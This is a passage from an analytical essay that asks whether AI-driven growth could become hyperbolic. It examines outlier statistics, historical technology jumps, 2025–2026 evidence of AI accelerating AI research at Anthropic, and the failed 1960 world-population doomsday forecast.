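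The argument for counting whole runs applies even more strongly to a hyperbola, where the level reached determines each year's growth rate. The whole sequence of a smooth takeoff might be exceptional even if no single year looks strange compared with the year before.

However, runs of accelerating growth don't have obvious beginnings and ends, as drawdowns do. If Roodman's single curve is right, most of economic history since 10,000 BCE belongs to one run. A takeoff would then be the latest part of that run, and there would be no other runs to compare that run with.

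### Doublings and jumps

Smooth growth and a change in the growth law are easier to tell apart in doubling times than in monthly readings. On a hyperbola, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the fastest doubling is only one regular step ahead of the second fastest. A change in the growth law changes that factor. In the table's example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last while β is 0.5, and half as long once β has settled at 1.

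World output has doubled fewer than twenty times since 10,000 BCE, and the early doublings are poorly dated. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied Christiano's doubling test to this record in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period at most four times as long. Output doubled in the 1,000 years after 4000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming. A takeoff that failed the test would therefore be very unusual among doublings, but a smooth hyperbola with β of 2 or less passes it.

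There are more data on jumps in individual technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. For example, if a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and a new model adds 200 units after five years, the model delivers 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early. The project examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years. Ten events produced jumps of over 100 years that were also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

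These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. In the AI Impacts sample, 12 of the 38 trends had a large, clear jump. The blog post *a prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that only about 4 in 50 technologies would meet the same standard, and its author suspects that even this is too high.

A smooth takeoff can appear to have jumps if the researcher extrapolates the wrong curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the growth of those ships was closer to hyperbolic, and on a hyperbolic curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The naval ships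 show eleven jumps in tonnage and six in weight under linear or exponential extrapolation, and none under hyperbolic extrapolation.

The hyperbola makes these outliers disappear partly because it predicts ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. A ship of any size could therefore be ahead of the trend by at most the time left before that date. An analyst who accepts a hyperbola as the normal trend cannot call anything near its blow-up date too large. The prediction also proved wrong, since on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

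The same method gives odd results for a takeoff. If world output normally grows by 3% a year and then doubles in a single year, it reaches the new level about 22 years early. To arrive a century early, output would have to grow twentyfold in a year. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power per unit of weight. A doubling of the world economy in one year would therefore be a minor event in this population. This mostly shows that years of progress can't be compared across unrelated measures.

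Changes in the rate of progress may be a better comparison. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts gives enough detail to compare several:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe, after the printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 times |
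| Flight speed record, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year | 14 times |
| Land speed record, from the first jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
| Brightest artificial light, from the 1940s | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | 180 times |

A takeoff that made AI progress ten times faster would fall well within this range. This is some evidence that a tenfold speed-up would not be unique, but these measures are narrow, and a car speed record does little to speed up research elsewhere. Nobody has worked out the shape of the tail either, and Grace lists the distribution of step sizes among the questions left for later work.

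### How reliable are tests for outliers?

Even a large population doesn't guarantee agreement about which events are outliers. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, re-examined the Nasdaq's 1,543 drawdowns from 1971 to 2000. When they fitted a curve of the kind Sornette had used to all the drawdowns, nearly all of the largest 10% deviated from it. When they fitted the curve only to drawdowns ranked between the top 10% and the top 1%, even the worst crashes were not outliers. Similarly, among American insurance losses from catastrophes, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake looked like outliers beside a curve fitted to all the losses, but not beside one fitted to the tail. Janczura and Weron conclude that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature".

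Their simulations show that fitting the wrong model can produce false dragon kings. They repeatedly drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a power-law tail, so the samples contained no true dragon kings. Then they fitted a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail, and tested whether the fourth-largest number was an outlier at the 95% level. A sound test would give a false alarm in about 5% of samples, but theirs gave one in 52% or 97%, depending on the range used for the fit.

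Sornette and Ouillon reply that a test confined to the largest 10% of drawdowns finds no outliers because those drawdowns form one group. They argue that the fit to all the data still shows that small and large drawdowns follow different distributions, which suggests different mechanisms. This is a reasonable defence of two regimes, though a single distribution with a fatter tail might also explain the data. The reply also expands the special group from the roughly 1% of drawdowns that Sornette originally singled out, mostly famous crashes, to about 150 falls in 29 years. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review of the wider field, similarly finds that dragon kings are difficult to tell apart from ordinary large events and that the evidence is inconclusive in several cases.

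Chance alone can produce impressive gaps. Main and Naylor (2012), in *Extreme events and predictability of catastrophic failure in composite materials*, examine how sampling affects claims about extreme earthquakes and ruptures. As Li and colleagues report, they warn that the largest event drawn from a power law can be ten or more times the size of the second largest. A result that Pisarenko and Sornette use in their test shows how often this happens. For independent draws from a power law, the chance that the largest exceeds the second largest by a factor of more than R is

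R^(−μ),

however many draws there are. A tenfold gap therefore has a probability of 1% at μ = 2, 10% at μ = 1 and 28% at μ = 0.55. The fatter the tail, the less a giant at the top proves.

Pisarenko and Sornette designed their tests to detect a single anomalous event among a few tens of observations. In one test, they rank the events by size and measure the gap between each event and the next one down as the logarithm of their ratio. They then multiply the gap below the largest event by 1, the gap below the second largest by 2, and so on. Under a power law, all these weighted gaps have the same average. If the weighted gap below the largest event is far above the average of the others, that event is probably an outlier. The test doesn't require an estimate of μ.

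The results still depend on the number of gaps compared and the test used. London passes as normal when the gap between it and the next British city is compared with only the next two to four gaps, but it counts as a dragon king when the comparison includes five or more. A second test, based on a fitted power law, put the probability of a city as large as London at 9.8%, just below the lenient 10% threshold for a dragon king. Moscow and Saint Petersburg are dragon kings on the first test but not on the second.

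The first test is useless with only a few growth episodes. Hanson's estimates are doubtful, but they imply that the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If AI started a new growth mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks, growth would be about 160 times as fast as under industry. Using the growth rate as the size of each episode, the test would give a p-value of about 0.7, which is no evidence of an outlier. The economy would have to double in far less than a trillionth of a second to bring the p-value below 0.1.

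The absurd answer comes partly from having so few episodes and partly from the size of the earlier steps. Li and colleagues call the second problem masking, where one outlier prevents a test from detecting another. If farming and industry were dragon kings, treating them as ordinary events sets the threshold for another one far too high. Excluding them would avoid the masking but leave almost nothing to compare a takeoff with.

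### One takeoff and no population

A sceptic can therefore say that "dragon king" has no statistical meaning here and would only be another way of calling the takeoff very large. An event is an outlier only relative to a distribution of similar events, and a takeoff would happen only once.

The way people choose the comparison makes this worse. Sornette and Ouillon discuss a study of Colorado River floods that combined 42 years of measurements with two much older floods, one more than 1,200 years old. The old floods looked abnormally large, but the largest flood in a millennium should be much larger than the largest in four decades, even if the river hasn't changed. Comparing a takeoff, perhaps the fastest growth in 10,000 years, with annual growth since 1950 would repeat the mistake.

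The best reply is that the mechanism can justify the label without a population of comparable events. Sornette and Ouillon accept that no universal method exists for diagnosing dragon kings, and the hurricane researchers applied the label without an excess of large events. On this view, a takeoff driven by feedback that earlier growth lacked would be a dragon king even if no test could show that it was too large for the normal tail. But this ignores the half of the definition that requires exceptional size, and defenders of the reply would still have to explain why the new feedback would produce exceptional growth.

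Earthquake research shows the danger of relying on a plausible mechanism. The theory of characteristic earthquakes holds that a section of a fault repeatedly builds up stress and releases it in earthquakes of similar size. Li and colleagues treat the idea as closely related to dragon kings but report that its forecasts failed. After 1979, large earthquakes were more frequent in zones rated low-potential under one version of the theory. At Parkfield in California, where six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred since the 1850s, the next came more than ten years after the 95% forecast interval ended. Hazard estimates based on the same approach made a magnitude 9 earthquake near Tohoku in Japan seem essentially impossible before one happened in 2011.

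Researchers can guard against this by defining the mechanism before they look at the sizes. For earthquakes, Sornette proposes using physical models to identify the regions where dragon kings should occur, independently of the earthquake record. Li and colleagues describe a promising distinction of this kind, based on computer simulations. Some simulated ruptures stop by themselves soon after they begin and reach a magnitude of at most about 6 to 6.5, while others run away and stop only at a strong barrier. The stress and friction on the fault determine which type occurs, so researchers can define the two types without a catalogue of giant earthquakes. The closest equivalent for AI is whether the returns to research, r, exceed 1, which researchers can try to measure without waiting for many takeoffs.

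## Has the growth law of AI already changed?

Existing estimates of r are too imprecise to show whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Forecasters can also look for this feedback loop in the pace of progress, because AI that greatly speeds up AI research should make capability grow faster.

AI capability has been growing faster, but that could happen without AI speeding up its own development. Developers might be adding computing power at an increasing rate, or people might have found a better way to train models. The growth law changes in the relevant sense only if AI does more and more of the research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The data from 2025 and 2026 measure the pace of progress well but are much weaker evidence of its cause.

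### Revenue

Revenue pays for research, and its growth seems to be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

But the growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts don't. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold and 8-fold. This looks like hyperbolic growth for a few years, but the total can never grow more than 10-fold a year. Todd asks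 whether Anthropic can keep up its growth rate once it earns most of the revenue.

### Two measures of capability

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 was a doubling every 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158 days), or about sevenfold growth a year.

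The two rates are not strictly comparable, because METR (2026) changed the tasks for its newer version and did not re-estimate most of the older models. The measure is also weakest on long tasks, where the latest progress would show. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Metavert adds that METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, and that several newer models have no time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

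The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although the early figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller change in the time horizon, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests what kind of change this was by fitting eight curves to the early part of four data series and checking how well each curve predicts the next six months. The series are the capability index, the logarithm of the time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three had accelerated. The best overall predictor for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning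 models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. This suggests that a better training method caused the 2024 acceleration, and people could have found that method without much help from AI.

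However, the test is not decisive against hyperbolic growth. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and the hyperbola that Epoch AI tried is not the one that the growth equation produces. If the time horizon x follows the growth equation with a positive β, then

ln x = constant − (1/β)·ln(t_c − t).

Epoch AI's candidate for the same logarithm was a + b/(t_c − t), which climbs far more steeply near t_c. Data could rule out that curve and still be compatible with a positive β.

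### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

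Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the capability index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

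Including models that Anthropic has not released changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the same pace before and after. With the internal models added, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks the single jump no longer fits. The acceleration surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

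METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Readers can check the estimated speed-up against the published index, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about its cause.

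Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the true figure was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

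### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra explains. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If software supplied half of the old growth and computing power grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

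Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress two to three times then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the labour needed to ten times as much. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

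If METR is right, either compute restricts research less than the pessimists believe, or AI also makes each experiment more productive. At an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, even unlimited labour only doubles research output, so software progress could never reach the 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up that Cotra's argument requires. If AI accounts for only 80% of the extra pace, the required speed-up falls to between 2.2- and 2.6-fold, which is still above the twofold limit.

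A tenfold speed-up would also mean that most of the gradual automation described earlier was complete. If AI and people were interchangeable, AI would supply nine-tenths of the research labour (s = 0.9). The exponent β = φ + λs − 1 is positive when r is greater than 1/s, so r would need to exceed only 1.11 for growth to feed on itself. With a fourfold speed-up, AI would supply three-quarters of the labour (s = 0.75), and r would need to exceed 1.33. These thresholds are optimistic because people and AI are not yet interchangeable. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

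Surveys of staff could err in either direction. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR (2026) also distinguishes speed from value, since someone who uses AI to finish ten extra tasks quickly gains little if the tasks weren't worth doing. On the other hand, METR (2026) thinks its trial of AI's effect on software developers now underestimates the gains, because the developers tend to leave out the tasks they expect AI to help with most.

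The volume of code is another clue. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tries to infer from Anthropic's reported code output how much its researchers have sped up. A reply to his analysis considers the simplest case, in which researchers spend half their time coding and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their output, by spending all their time on the other work. A larger rise in code means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

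### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If computing power is scarce, AI can help most by getting more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability on eight AI research problems written for the purpose. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

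A model that matches the expert's score with half the computing time gets a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months). A faster rise in general ability doesn't explain the whole change, because the multiplier now doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch index, compared with every 15.7 points before.

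The quality of the final results has grown at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the expert's score. Both trends can be right, because gains usually get harder to find late in a run. If the expert's score barely rises in the last 20 of the 40 hours, a slightly better model can reach the final score in half the time, so a small gain in quality doubles the multiplier. The three-month figure is therefore a better guide to how much computing power AI saves than to how much better its discoveries are getting.

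Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature, nor was there one in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts produced none on these problems either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The experts combined known methods in 72% of their submissions, tuned existing recipes in 20% and modified a known component in 8%. They were better than the models at telling real gains from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

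The benchmark also gives models a clear score to aim at, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop isn't statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by similar proportions, so the test gives no evidence that progress is slower on messier problems.

TasteVal does not test how well models choose which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by having models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree with each other on an estimated 77%.

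Jaffe and Sherburn also put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model. The probability that improving research taste alone could drive a runaway takeoff rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the trend continues and that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on problems that need a single chip.

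### Where the gains get stuck

Speeding up one stage of research helps less if another stage is the bottleneck. Finding new ideas may be such a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the progress on TasteVal to better tuning and adaptation of known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require novel ideas. Models have at least become more persistent. Older ones often struggled to improve much on their first solutions. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 21% of the runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 still produced a better result, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

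Product development may have a similar limit. A commenter on Kwa's analysis reports that cheaper code lets developers test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. As an illustration, if three times as much coding produced only a third more useful products, and products rose as a fixed power of coding, the exponent would be about 0.26. Ten times as much coding would then produce only 1.8 times as many products, compared with 3.2 times under Cotra's square-root assumption for research labour. The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on the exponent for the work it speeds up.

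Testing an idea in AI research mostly means running experiments on chips, so faster coding could simply leave researchers waiting for computing power. TasteVal suggests that AI can offset some of that delay by choosing better experiments.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is more direct evidence about frontier AI research than experience with product development is, but Anthropic redacted the details.

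### What would show a closed loop?

The main measurements of capability compare as follows:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon | Not given | 40% faster | October 2024 |
| WeirdML index | Steady | The same | None |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | Set at 1 | 1.9 | October 2025 |
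| TasteVal compute multiplier | Doubling in 14 months | Doubling in 3 months | December 2025 |
| TasteVal final score | Doubling in 14.6 months | The same | None |

The researchers describe each acceleration as a step from one pace to another, whereas a positive β would make the pace keep rising. Over a long period, a series of steps can look like a continuous rise, and the first and fourth rows could be two such steps. If the two indexes are comparable, progress went from 8 points a year to 15, and then to 28 at Anthropic or 21 across all developers. But reasoning models probably explain the first step, and AI probably caused most of the second, so the two may not follow a single law.

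The data suggest that AI's growth law is changing. AI probably now supplies a substantial part of the research effort, at least at Anthropic, so the amplifier, once almost inactive, is now operating. But the data don't establish that growth has become hyperbolic, because a large one-off gain in productivity could look the same for a year or more.

Under the research equation, such a gain would fade slowly. Suppose new tools double the pace of progress overnight and then stop improving. The pace drifts back to its old level as ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and a research workforce growing by 50% a year, the pace is still about 1.6 times its old level after twelve months, and averages about 1.8 times that level over the year. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore doesn't rule out a one-time gain. On a hyperbola, the pace would keep rising.

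Even if AI progress sped up, researchers would need to adjust for changes in staff and experimental compute. The most useful measure is the one Christiano proposed to Yudkowsky, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If, after that adjustment, each halving of that requirement takes less time than the last, better software is speeding up its own improvement by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

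A laboratory could test the cause more directly by randomly assigning its newest AI to some research teams and the previous generation to others, with the same staff and computing power, and comparing how quickly they make software more efficient. The speedup needed for growth to accelerate depends on φ. At φ = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71% of its previous level, because the next ideas are harder to find. AI that is better by one such doubling must therefore speed up research by more than 41%. At φ = 0, close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, it must more than double the speed of research.

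METR saw some of the data that such a test needs. According to Bot Mutiny, METR examined evidence that it could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic withheld this evidence from the public to avoid helping other developers move faster.

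## If it is a trend, can its date be read off the curve?

Suppose that later measurements do show AI capability following a hyperbola. Forecasters could then work out when it will blow up, because the time left is 1/(β × growth rate) and they can estimate both numbers long before anything dramatic happens. World output, which grows at about 3% a year, shows how far such estimates can vary. If it followed a hyperbola, the number of years left would be:

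| Growth rate | β = 0.3 | β = 0.55 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 167 | 91 | 50 |
| 3% | 111 | 61 | 33 |
| 4% | 83 | 45 | 25 |

At 3% growth, raising β from 0.3 to 1 makes the blow-up date almost eighty years earlier. The date also depends on which period of data forecasters use. Roodman's fit to the whole record since 10,000 BCE has a median blow-up date of 2047, but combining the same exponent with today's growth rate gives a date around 2087.

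The exponent β is harder to measure than the growth rate, because it depends on how the growth rate changes. Suppose forecasters measure growth twice, each time with a standard error of 10% of the measured rate, and the level doubles twice in between. They know β only to about ±0.1. If their estimate is 0.3, the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.4, which at 3% growth would put the blow-up 167 or 83 years away. After four doublings, the margin falls to ±0.05.

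### When the exponent drifts

Even a perfect measurement of β gives the right date only if β stays the same. Rearranging the rule gives 1/growth rate = β × time left, so on a hyperbola the inverse of the growth rate falls by β every year. At 3% growth the inverse is 33.3, so with β = 0.3 it reaches zero after 111 years.

If β rises by 0.01 a year, with no jump in the level or the growth rate, the inverse falls by 0.3t + 0.005t² over t years. This fall reaches 33.3 in year 57.

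| Year | Growth if β stays at 0.3 | Growth if β rises | Blow-up year calculated from the rising β at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 111 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 85 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 3.9% | 71 |
| 30 | 4.1% | 5.0% | 63 |
| 40 | 4.7% | 7.5% | 59 |
| 50 | 5.5% | 17.1% | 57 |

In year 20 the two growth rates differ by less than a third of a percentage point, which ordinary booms and recessions would hide. But one curve is 91 years from its blow-up and the other is 37 years from its own. Even forecasters who knew the current value of β exactly would keep predicting too late a date. Gradual automation could produce this kind of drift, since β rises as AI takes over a larger share of research.

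A change in the growth rate has a similar effect. If extra investment gradually raised growth from 3% to 6% while β stayed at 0.55, the time left would fall from 61 years to 30.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

World population provides the best-known test of this method, because the predicted date has just passed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve:

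population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to β = 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. According to a news report in *Science*, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

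The three engineers thought people could have predicted the date centuries in advance. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins show how a hyperbolic forecast should become more precise as the date approaches, but they are valid only if the curve holds until then. It doesn't hold indefinitely into the past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago.

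Demographers were unimpressed by the forecast, and the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But population ran ahead of the curve for about three decades. The table compares actual population with the curve, using milestones listed by Johansen and Sornette and the current figure of about 8.3 billion from DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The last column applies the time-left rule to each period's average growth, counting from the middle of the period.

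| World population | Year reached | Year on the 1960 curve | Average annual growth since the row above | Blow-up date implied by that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1933 | – | – |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1964 | 1.2% | 2024 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 2.1% | 2015 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1989 | 1.7% | 2038 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 1.5% | 2058 |
| 8.3 billion | 2026 | 2004 | 1.2% | 2095 |

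The historian Alan MacEachern says in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, halfway to the date. Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Growth had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) and in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette. When Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science* in 1987, population was still ahead of the forecast, but growth had been slowing for almost two decades.

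The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the blow-up date implied by the growth rate moved from 2015 to 2058, receding 43 years in about 26. When the date recedes faster than time passes, growth is slowing. Someone who compared only population size with the curve would have missed this until the 1990s.

### Why population left the curve

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

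Nobody could have predicted this choice from the equation, because it combines births and deaths into a single growth rate. When the forecast appeared, growth had been speeding up because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. But death rates cannot fall below zero. If births equal 3.5% of the population each year, growth cannot exceed 3.5% even if nobody dies. The curve requires faster growth than that from 1998 onwards. A forecaster who separated births from deaths could therefore have seen that the acceleration would end well before 2026 unless birth rates rose. Demographers at the time objected that population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but this objection is weaker because the curve breaks that limit only in its last year and a half.

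Von Foerster and his colleagues did discuss slower growth. They wrote that keeping population constant would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate then fell by about that much, largely because people wanted smaller families.

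In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that critics take the date too seriously. In Rocha's view, von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected some form of control to keep population within bounds. This is a fair defence of von Foerster's intentions, but it implies that the fitted curve doesn't predict the future by itself. The expectation of control came from ideas about how societies regulate themselves, and the 24 population estimates didn't show what form the control would take or when it would begin.

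The economist Javier Birchenall, whose article in *Science* prompted Rocha's reply, calls the failure a warning about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". The curve was fitted to nearly 2,000 years of data, but world population doubled fewer than four times in that period, from about 300 million to 4 billion in 1974. The forecasters therefore had little evidence about the rapid growth they were extrapolating.

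### Johansen and Sornette's date

Johansen and Sornette returned to the problem in 2001 with population figures up to 1998. They also used estimates of world output and six stock market indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones going back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy were approaching a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The simplest hyperbolic fit to population gave 2078. Johansen and Sornette then added oscillations that become more frequent as the blow-up approaches, a pattern Sornette also looks for in financial bubbles. With the oscillations, the best fit gave 2056 and another gave 2079. To test how much the date depended on particular data points, they repeated the analysis on eight versions of the data, leaving out some of the earliest or latest figures or adding one for 1999. Seven versions produced the range around 2052. The eighth,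 which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different result. It contained only the data available before growth slowed, so it is the closest to what a forecaster would have had while growth was still accelerating.

The date is hard to determine because changing the exponent can offset a later blow-up. Johansen and Sornette found many combinations of date and exponent that fitted almost equally well. Moving the blow-up from 2030 to 2050 improved the fit to recent population figures but worsened it for the early ones. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a blow-up near 2100 fits the history of population reasonably well if the exponent in von Foerster's formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99. However, that curve has population growing at only 0.8% a year in 1960, when the real rate was about 2%. Growth rates can therefore rule out some curves that fit the population totals.

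Johansen and Sornette's strongest argument was that several data series gave roughly the same date. But they tested world output by choosing 2040, 2050 and 2060 as possible dates and checking whether the data fell near a straight line, so that test did not produce an independent estimate of the date. For the Dow Jones, a simple fit gave 2068. A more elaborate fit gave 2053, after they rejected most candidate fits because the parameters looked unreasonable.

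The Dow Jones fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. This was a respectable forecast for two decades ahead, but steady growth of 6.5% a year from 2000 would have given the same figures. The forecast is therefore little evidence that the index is on a hyperbola, or that 2053 is the right date.

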